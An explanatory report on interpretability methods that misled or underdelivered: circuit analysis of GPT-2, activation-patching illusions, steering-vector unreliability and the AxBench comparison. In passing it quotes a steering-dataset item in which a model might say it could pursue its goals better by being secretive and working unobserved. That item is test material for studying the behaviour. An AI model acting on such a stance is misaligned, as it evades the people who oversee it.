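# Dead ends and negative results in interpretability, and the serial time they consumed

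## What a dead end is and what serial time means

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A network computes its outputs using millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure sets from data. Developers design this procedure, but they don't write the computation it produces and usually don't know what that computation is. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, look for the computation inside the network and test their guesses by intervening there.

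Much interpretability research aims to reverse-engineer trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the job into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If that succeeded, developers could look for deception or dangerous abilities directly instead of waiting for them to show up in a model's answers. Whether this would make AI systems safer is less clear than the field's rhetoric suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls the assumption that it would "largely untested".

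Researchers used several interpretability methods for months or years before someone showed that the methods were misleading, explained too little, or did worse than simpler tools. To judge whether researchers could have avoided losing that time, the reader needs to know roughly what they were looking for.

### A sentence with two names

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues investigated how it does this. Researchers still use the task as a test case, partly because its one-word answer is easy to score (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 2026).

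A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. It computes these scores through a series of layers. GPT-2 small has 12. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each input token. Each layer takes the activations as input and adds something to them. Attention heads do part of this work by moving information from one position in the text to another, for instance from an earlier name to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next token. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in every layer, 144 in all.

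A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this name has occurred before". Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation further along that direction means more of the property. Sharkey and colleagues concede that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature. Single neurons also make poor units of analysis, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders, the method behind the largest reversal in this history, to solve that problem.

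A linear probe is an easy way to look for a feature. Researchers collect activations from many sentences, label each by whether the name at that position is a repeat, and fit a classifier that only compares a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a threshold. If the classifier is right on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

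Wang and colleagues made many such changes and arrived at a circuit, a set of components that they claim carries out one identifiable computation. Their circuit has 26 attention heads and works in three steps. It finds the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Some heads detect the repeated name, others keep the "name mover" heads from reading it, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

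They then tested the circuit on its own by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who gave what to whom but preserves the grammar. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's gap in score between the two names. This percentage measures faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the computation the model performs. Wang and colleagues reported that the measure is incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some for which the two differed by 3.09 logits, compared with the intact model's gap of 3.56.

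### Four bad outcomes, and the one that counts as a dead end

People say that a piece of research "didn't work" when they mean quite different things.

Sometimes the finding is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper's own experiment uses BERT, another language model, with random parameters, so the network has learned nothing. A simple probe on the activations still predicted better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the network represents sentiment. The paper attributes such errors partly to missing statistical corrections and partly to a mismatch between what researchers measure (a classifier can read sentiment off the activations) and what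 they claim (the network computes it).

An observation can also hold up when its explanation is false. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the gap in score fell by only 5%, because other heads made up the loss. They named these "backup" heads and guessed that training had made the model robust to broken parts. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disturbed components by varying amounts instead of deleting them. If a backup switches on only after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. They found that the contribution changed linearly with the strength of the signal they were disturbing. On this account, the heads suppress the answer all along, and deleting the name movers only lifts that suppression. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the name-completion circuit fit the pattern. If they are right, the compensation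 is real, but the heads are not backups.

A true finding that researchers apply too broadly is a different case. Suppose we insert "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the example, so that both names now occur twice. The three-step recipe drops both names and has nothing left to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" by about 2.1 logits, or odds of roughly 89 to 11. The isolated circuit favoured "Mary" even more, by 2.7 logits. With a third "Mary" in the text, the circuit's preference was 3.2 logits and the full model's was 1.2. They traced the circuit's stronger preference to the test procedure. Removing everything outside the circuit also removes the paths by which the heads that detect repeats could register a second "Mary", so the isolated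 circuit only ever counts "John" as repeated.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found another limit by looking at the sentences GPT-2 small gets wrong. The published circuit agrees with the model 99.5% of the time when the model picks the right name, but reproduces only 15.2% of its mistakes. Adding 63 more combinations of head and position to the circuit partly closed this gap, raising the share of errors it reproduced on fresh sentences from 14% to 75%. These limits don't make the 2022 result false for the sentences and the measure it used, but they show that it covers less than a reader would naturally have supposed.

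Other methods work but do worse than existing ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported in 2025 that they had tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. This is a downstream task, meaning one that can be stated and measured without mentioning interpretability. The sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probe, which was the baseline, the simple existing method that a new one has to beat. This is close to what machine learning researchers ordinarily mean by a negative result, which Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) define in *Position* as a failure to reject the hypothesis that a method predicts no better than existing methods. The definition fits interpretability awkwardly, because there is nothing to compare an explanation with until someone names a task.

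The DeepMind team later cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders. This is another kind of outcome, a decision about how people spend their time. Such a decision may follow from a finding that was false or stretched too far, or from a method losing a comparison. It may also have unrelated causes, such as funding ending or researchers finding work they prefer.

In this report, a "dead end" is a line of work that its own researchers abandon or cut back because it did not deliver what they wanted from it. The DeepMind decision counts, but only for that team and that purpose, since Smith and colleagues say they do not think sparse autoencoders are useless and kept them as a tool. The name-completion circuit does not count because, although its explanation has shrunk, people were still learning from it in 2026. A false finding is not by itself a dead end, since its discoverers can correct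 it and carry on. Nor is a programme that merely lost its funding.

The definition is awkward because it depends on what researchers decide. A hopeless approach doesn't count as a dead end as long as people keep working on it, and a team may abandon an approach that would have worked with another year of effort. The alternative is to judge independently which approaches are hopeless, but that requires knowledge that was missing at the time.

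None of these outcomes has to be a waste. Karl and colleagues cite a famous negative result, a 1994 paper that documented why an early type of network was so hard to train. They also note that when failures go unpublished, other groups run much the same experiments and fail again. But a valuable result can still come late. It was useful to compare sparse autoencoders with linear probes, for example, but one can still ask why the comparison came only in 2025.

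### Calendar time, person-time and serial time

Suppose a question takes twelve tests to settle, and each test takes one person one month. The person-time, or total labour, is twelve person-months. The calendar time, from start to finish, depends on whether the tests can run at the same time. If they are independent, twelve people can finish in a month and one person in a year. If each test needs the result of the one before, the work takes a year whether the team has one member or a hundred, because only one person can work at a time.

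Serial time is calendar time that adding researchers cannot shorten, because each step needs the result of the one before. Twelve one-month tests take one month of serial time if they are independent and twelve if each depends on the last. Most real projects probably fall somewhere between. If four of the tests form a chain and the other eight are independent, three people can finish in four months, with one working on the chain and two sharing the rest. Adding a fourth person would not let them finish sooner. Some AI safety researchers argue that their field will run short of serial time more than of people.

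The search for the name-completion circuit was partly serial and partly parallel. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the final scores, and found the name movers. Next they looked for the heads that feed the name movers, and then for the heads that feed those. In a fourth round, they looked for where some of that last group get their information. Each round depended on the results of the one before, so the rounds had to run in order. Within a round, the test of one head did not depend on the test of another, so a larger team or more computers could have run them side by side.

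Publication dates show only how much calendar time passed. If researchers find a flaw in a method two years after it was published, the work may have needed the full two years because each step depended on the one before, or it may have needed only two months, with nobody looking for the flaw during the other twenty-two. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each step needed before it could start.

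The work in such a delay can be divided into three parts, though the names used here are not standard. Build time is spent making a method good enough to judge, test time running the decisive test, and persuasion time getting others to act on the result. Each part can be serial or parallel, and there may be idle time between them.

Build time has no obvious end, since a disappointing result may only mean that the method needs more improvement. Smith and colleagues call it "extremely hard" to distinguish fundamental problems from fixable ones. Persuasion can be slow even inside the team that ran the test. The DeepMind researchers found their own result disheartening, but they changed course only because other groups had negative results too.

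For each failure, we should ask whether finding out had to take that long. It seems it did not for the sentence with the repeated "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues tried very similar passages on the full model, which then put the wrong name first 23% of the time, but they did not report running the isolated circuit on them. Nainani and colleagues ran that test two years later, with 200 prompts for each variant, on a model that was small even in 2022. Since the circuit and similar prompts were already available in 2022 and the test was easy to run, most of those two years were probably idle.

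## Activation patching that works for the wrong reason

The phrase "interpretability illusion" comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of single neurons by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). They ran BERT on more than 600,000 sentences from four datasets and read the ten from each dataset that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about what a song meant. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages opened with a date and recounted an event, and those from novels described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each dataset suggested a clear meaning for the neuron that the others contradicted.

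Many other neurons and random directions behaved the same way. These neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. A pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that neuron or direction for anything.

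Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the topic changes with the dataset. Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators, who differed widely in how readily they saw one. They recommended testing on several datasets. They also found some directions that tracked the same words in all four, so their results do not rule out directions with stable meanings.

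### From whole components to single directions

Activation patching should be a stricter test than that study's, because it changes activations instead of only observing them. Suppose we want to know which part of a model supplies "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". We run the model on that sentence and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head. Then we run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replace the same component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

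A component usually carries many features at once, and patching all of it doesn't isolate any of them. If features are directions, researchers can patch one direction and leave the rest alone. Call the saved activation *a*, the activation in the second run *b*, and the direction *v*, a vector of length one. The dot product *v·a* measures how far *a* extends along *v*. The patch replaces *b* with

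*b* + (*v·a* − *v·b*) *v*

which agrees with *a* along *v* and with *b* in every perpendicular direction. The same idea extends to subspaces, which are sets of several directions.

Finding *v* is the hard part. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it. Researchers first guess a variable that the network might compute, such as whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence about Mary and John. They collect pairs of sentences that differ in this variable and work out what the model should answer if a patch switched the variable. An optimiser then adjusts *v*, leaving the network's weights fixed, so that patching along *v* produces those answers as often as possible. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches that give the expected answer. The procedure does not check how a patch produces that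 answer.

### A direction with two useless halves

A patch along *v* can change the answer only if the two inputs differ along *v* (otherwise the activation stays the same) and moving the activation along *v* affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that *v* can combine two unrelated parts, one meeting each condition, even though neither part determines the answer when the network runs normally.

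Let *n* be a direction along which the two inputs differ but which the rest of the network ignores. They call it causally disconnected. Let *d* be a direction that could change the output but has the same value for both inputs, which they call dormant. Take *n* and *d* to be perpendicular and of length one, and let *v* = (*n* + *d*)/√2. Since *d·a* equals *d·b*, the difference along *v* comes entirely from *n*, and the patch adds

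½ (*n·a* − *n·b*) (*n* + *d*)

to the activation. The rest of the network ignores the *n* part of this sum. The *d* part reaches the output and changes it. The patch has measured a difference along a direction that doesn't matter and written it into one that does.

For example, take a network with three hidden neurons. For an input *x*, the hidden values are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*. Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first also holds a copy of the input, but its output weight is zero. The second has the largest output weight, but its value is always zero.

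An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). We run the network on 1 and patch in the run on 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one. This adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch has full effect, yet the third neuron, the only one that normally carries the signal, still holds its old value of 1.

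Patching the first two neurons completely gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. So patching along (1, 1, 0), a direction within this pair of neurons, has a full effect, although patching the whole pair has none. Patching along the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0) would lower the output by 4. A complete patch includes both directions, so this drop cancels the rise of 4 along (1, 1, 0).

### The same thing in GPT-2

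Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Each layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which expands the 768 numbers for a token into 3,072 neurons and then compresses the result back to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded activation therefore cannot affect anything later, so there are many disconnected directions. The MLP adds its output to the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and write to.

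They chose the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the heads that signal which name position to avoid and the name movers that read this signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. They used DAS to learn one direction for the position of the names in the MLP and another in the residual stream just after the layer, then tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates. They mainly measured the average percentage by which a patch reduces the score gap between the right and the wrong name. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average, which is the patch's intended effect.

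| What the patch replaces | Reduction in score gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

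The MLP direction shows the same pattern as the three-neuron network. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removes almost half the gap. Most of this effect disappears when the researchers remove the disconnected part of the direction, which does not affect the rest of the network. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect after the same removal, although "disconnected" has a looser meaning there. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so the researchers removed only the part that the three main name movers cannot read.

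They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction inside it, with an even stronger effect. Training cannot have put a representation of name position into random weights. The information was already in the residual stream that feeds the MLP, and a random expansion preserves enough of it for an optimiser to exploit. They therefore expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components that pass a feature along.

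They recommend applying DAS to the residual stream, since everything at a token position passes through it, and checking more than the final output. Researchers can remove the disconnected part of a direction and patch again, or check whether the inputs normally differ in the part that affects the output. Patching the whole component is the comparison that takes the least work, and it would have revealed the problem here.

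### Facts that researchers can edit in the wrong place

A similar puzzle had already come up in work on factual knowledge. In 2022, Meng and colleagues tried to locate individual facts with a variant of patching called causal tracing. They added noise to the words naming the subject ("The Eiffel Tower") so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored clean activations at one location at a time to see which locations brought the answer back. They also introduced ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. Tracing seemed a natural guide to where to edit.

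In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results predict how well an edit works. After accounting for the layer edited, the tracing result for a fact explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in the edit's success. The researchers tried several editing methods and several versions of the editing problem, including some designed to resemble tracing more closely. The relationship was strongest when the model received the noised subject during the edit, as it does in tracing, but tracing still explained only an extra 3%. Edits could work well in layers where tracing had shown little effect.

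Makelov and colleagues suggest that a ROME edit can also work by switching on a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. ROME adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, multiplied by a number that depends on the activation, and a patch along one direction does nearly the same. In GPT-2 XL, they constructed one-direction patches that closely matched ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected parts of those directions, the patches had almost no effect, all scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model is certain of the new answer.

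An edit is supposed to change the model, so it may use any pathway that works. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored at the edited location. This explanation fits Hase and colleagues' finding well, though the comparison with ROME measured only the edited answer and the general disturbance to the layer, not whether the two methods have the same effects on related facts.

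Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to train directions that switched the model's answer about one landmark to its answer about another. The effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part of each direction or patched the whole MLP.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group that developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They accept that these directions exist but regard them as discoveries about how a network distributes information. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and these can include directions that don't affect the next step, so a good representation may have a disconnected part.

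To show this, they apply the removal check to the third neuron of the three-neuron network, which obviously carries the signal. Raising that neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5. The direction fails the check because it keeps only 20% of its effect.

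This calculation is weaker than it looks because the patching formula assumes a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it would make the loss even larger, but the rescaled vector gives an output of 5, which is no loss. However, (1, 1, 0) also passes after rescaling, so this result doesn't vindicate the check. With only one output, all directions that affect it have the same connected part, so this network is too small for the check to separate good directions from bad ones. The check can separate them in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

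Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, on a task that GPT-2 small gets right 91.6% of the time. DAS had reached about 85% in their own work on another model, and they read 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also argue that the score gap can mislead, since a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the gap without changing anything that matters. That example is rather far from the actual case, where the gap averaged about 3.5 logits and halving it cuts the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size is large for a single component, because three such components together would flip the answer.

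Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the factual-recall experiments was fitted to a single pair of facts. With only one example, an optimiser can find a direction that makes the model return the other answer but may not work for any other fact. This objection seems right, so the factual-recall patches are better evidence of what DAS can be made to do than of what it does in careful use.

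The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, DAS switched 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% when applied to the MLP. The groups disagree about what counts as part of the network's own computation. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that in a rotated coordinate system for the three-neuron network, (1, 1, 0) becomes the direction that carries the signal. In a real transformer, such a rotation would mix attention heads with MLPs, which Makelov and colleagues consider meaningful units because heads and MLPs do different kinds of work. They also find it implausible that strong signals in so many MLPs cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights seems to me their best evidence, at least against the claim that a working patch shows what a layer has learned.

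### How much of the effect comes from the training objective

In the table above, the learned direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%, although this was the successful case. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let *w* be the direction in which the output rises fastest. If θ is the angle between them and the output changes roughly linearly, patching the whole activation changes the output by

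|*w*| |Δ| cos θ

and the best single direction, which lies halfway between *w* and Δ, changes it by

½ |*w*| |Δ| (1 + cos θ).

The two effects are equal when *w* and Δ point the same way. When they are 60 degrees apart, patching the single direction has 1.5 times the effect of the whole patch. At 90 degrees, the whole patch has no effect, but patching the single direction still has a substantial one. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. In the first two neurons of the toy network, the inputs differ along (1, 0), the output depends on (0, 1), and the illusory direction (1, 1) lies halfway between them.

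So the illusion is an extreme case of a more general pattern, and a larger effect is not evidence that a direction isolates a feature better. The usual DAS objective rewards ever larger effects, which pushes training towards the halfway direction. On CausalGym, a published benchmark of such methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the effect of replacing the entire input. At the last activation before the output, this removed most of the excess across fourteen models. The excess doesn't always occur. On a version of the name-completion task with twenty names, even the most effective direction at that location had a smaller effect than the whole patch in every model.

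### Hidden pathways that someone put there on purpose

None of this shows how often a successful patch in a real model relies on a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but in their constructed examples it can also activate hidden pathways that make a wrong hypothesis look right.

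Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the harmful case measurable by planting such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every ordinary test sentence but can change the answer when an intervention pushes the network into an unusual state. Switching them off reveals which patches depended on them. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on planted pathways, provided these drove individual neurons outside their normal range. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A patched activation's distance from natural ones did not help identify the bad patches, and on the pronoun task it did worse than guessing.

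The results were more reassuring in unmodified models. Liu and Chen limited later neurons to their normal ranges and measured how much of each decision disappeared. By this test, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary patches, including those from DAS, depended on abnormal activity. The exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious when it was barred from the most obvious directions. Liu and Chen could not confirm that the mechanism was wrong, because there was no planted pathway to switch off.

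The test caught 80–94% of the bad patches when planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The study therefore shows that optimisers readily use hidden pathways when they exist, but not how common such pathways are in models that nobody has tampered with. Activation patching is not a dead end in the sense used here, since even its critics still use it.

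### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A patch that activates nothing abnormal and has exactly the expected effect may still not identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could enumerate the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

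A network that computes XOR contained 85 different circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit allowed on average about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. The researchers also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons whose patched behaviour matched each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. The causal tests could not determine which algorithm the network used, or where.

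The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These are toy networks, and enumerating every circuit is impossible in a language model, so the counts don't carry over directly. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

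Matches are so common partly because researchers can choose how to map activations to the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the complexity of the map, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm, so a perfect match is uninformative. DAS avoids this extreme by using only linear maps, which assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can store sequences in clearly non-linear ways, but that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The assumption is reasonable on that evidence, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since the directions that Makelov and colleagues and their critics disagree about are all linear.

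Méloux and colleagues suggest that the disagreement goes away once each side states what it wants from an explanation. If the aim is to predict or control the model's answers, a direction that does so reliably is useful whatever pathway it acts through. This helps with the argument over words, but less with finding deception by reading a network's computation, because someone who patches a direction and sees the expected change still needs to know whether the model uses that direction without intervention.

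## Steering vectors that work on average and fail on many inputs

Steering vectors are the simplest way to use a direction in a model's activations for someone who only wants to control the model. Researchers add the vector to the activations as the model runs, for example to make the model more honest or less inclined to flatter. This doesn't change the weights, so the effect disappears when they stop adding the vector.

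### How to make a steering vector

Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in December 2023, is a popular way to make steering vectors. It starts from questions with two possible answers, one that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. One question, used to study a model's belief that nobody is watching it, is whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with the options "(A) No" and "(B) Yes".

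Researchers run the model on the question followed by "B", and again on the question followed by "A". Each time they record the activation at the answer letter, in the residual stream at one chosen layer. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels whatever the two runs share, such as the subject of the question. The steering vector is the average difference over *N* questions:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(*x*, *y*₊) − *a*(*x*, *y*₋)]

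Here *x* is a question, *y*₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, *y*₋ is the other answer, and *a* is the recorded activation. Researchers shuffle the answer letters so that *y*₊ is "A" about half the time, because otherwise *v* might capture only the difference between "A" and "B".

To steer, they replace the activation *h* at that layer with *h* + λ*v*. At λ = 1, this adds the average difference between the activations for the two answers, and a negative λ steers the opposite way. They choose the layer and λ by testing several of each on held-out questions. Steering too strongly ruins the text, so they can't keep raising λ until the behaviour appears.

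### What the average hides

Suppose a steering vector raises the score of the desired answer by 2 on seven inputs out of ten and lowers it by 1 on the other three. The mean change is (7 × 2 − 3 × 1)/10 = +1.1. A vector that raised the score by 1.1 on all ten inputs would have the same mean. Anyone who wanted to keep a deployed model honest would much prefer the second vector, but they can't tell from the mean which one they have.

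In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report the effect of steering on each input. They used 40 datasets, on topics including political opinions, personality traits and attitudes to being shut down, and mainly tested two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For each input, they subtracted the other answer's logit from the desired answer's and measured how steeply the difference rose as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the desired answer on that input.

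The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the inputs had negative slopes. A bad choice of layer doesn't explain this, since a new search over layers on the worst datasets nearly always picked the same layer.

The answer letter explained part of the variation in the vector's effect across inputs, but much of it had no such explanation. On some datasets the vector worked much better when the desired answer was "B", and on others when it was "A", even though the training questions were balanced between the two. This differs from an ordinary preference for one letter, which would raise that letter's starting score but could still let the vector shift both kinds of question equally.

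Tan and colleagues also made vectors under a neutral prompt, then added a sentence such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to it. Vectors that steered well without the sentence mostly steered well with it, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the effect was weaker on average, and some vectors failed. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't show by itself.

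All these scores are based on which letter the model chooses in multiple-choice questions. Earlier work found that this choice usually agrees with what a model writes at length, but the study did not test whether that holds for its own vectors.

### Warning signs in the training data

The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models (rank correlation 0.77), so the difficulty comes largely from the behaviour or the questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause using Llama-2-7b and 36 such datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

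Two measurements predicted which datasets would steer poorly. The first is how closely the individual differences *a*(*x*, *y*₊) − *a*(*x*, *y*₋) agree in direction with their average. If their directions scatter, *v* is a compromise that may suit few of the inputs. The second is how cleanly the activations for the two answers separate along *v*. These activations formed two tight clusters in datasets that steered well and overlapped in those that steered poorly.

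Both measurements use activations that researchers must already record to make the vector, so checking them takes almost no extra work. Researchers can use them to identify datasets where steering is likely to be unreliable, but not to predict which inputs will go wrong.

Braun's longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours the model represents non-linearly. That may be right, but the correlations can't distinguish this explanation from two possible causes that Tan and colleagues had listed. The differences would also be scattered if a dataset mixed several behaviours or contained poor questions.

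Braun and colleagues also varied the prompts they used to make the vectors, such as by adding instructions or worked examples. All seven versions had similar average effects, but the cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. As with patching, success with one direction is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents the behaviour.

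### AxBench

These studies compare a steered model with an unsteered one, so they don't show whether steering works better than prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting for hundreds of concepts. It also included sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit, or latent, has a direction that can serve as a steering vector, and an automatic pipeline had already given the latents short descriptions.

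Wu and colleagues used 500 of these descriptions as concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, both open models from Google. They assembled 144 training examples for each concept. Half contained the concept, and another language model wrote those.

The benchmark has two tasks. In concept detection, a method must tell passages that contain the concept from passages that don't, including some that use a related word in another sense. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random positive passage ranks above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. In steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it to include the concept. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which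 is zero if any rating is zero. Each method that adds a vector was tried at 14 strengths on half the instructions, and the best strength was scored on the other half.

| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks in words | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to activations | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all weights (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
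| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | Subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | Uses the latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE-A | Uses the latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| LAT | Finds the main direction among differences of random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
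| PCA | Finds the main direction among positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | Uses a classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to make the example responses likelier | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

Three other methods were tested only on detection. Counting words scored 0.914, about as well as the latents that were best at detection, and two gradient-based methods did worse than guessing.

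Prompting was clearly the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Among the simple vectors, only difference of means beat the sparse autoencoders, and the margin was small. Difference of means averaged 0.239. Since the lowest possible score above zero is 1, at least three quarters of the responses it steered scored zero on at least one measure, as did more than four in five of those steered with sparse autoencoders. Prompting's average rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, while difference of means stayed at about 0.24.

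Methods that detected concepts well did not necessarily steer well. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst at steering. Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

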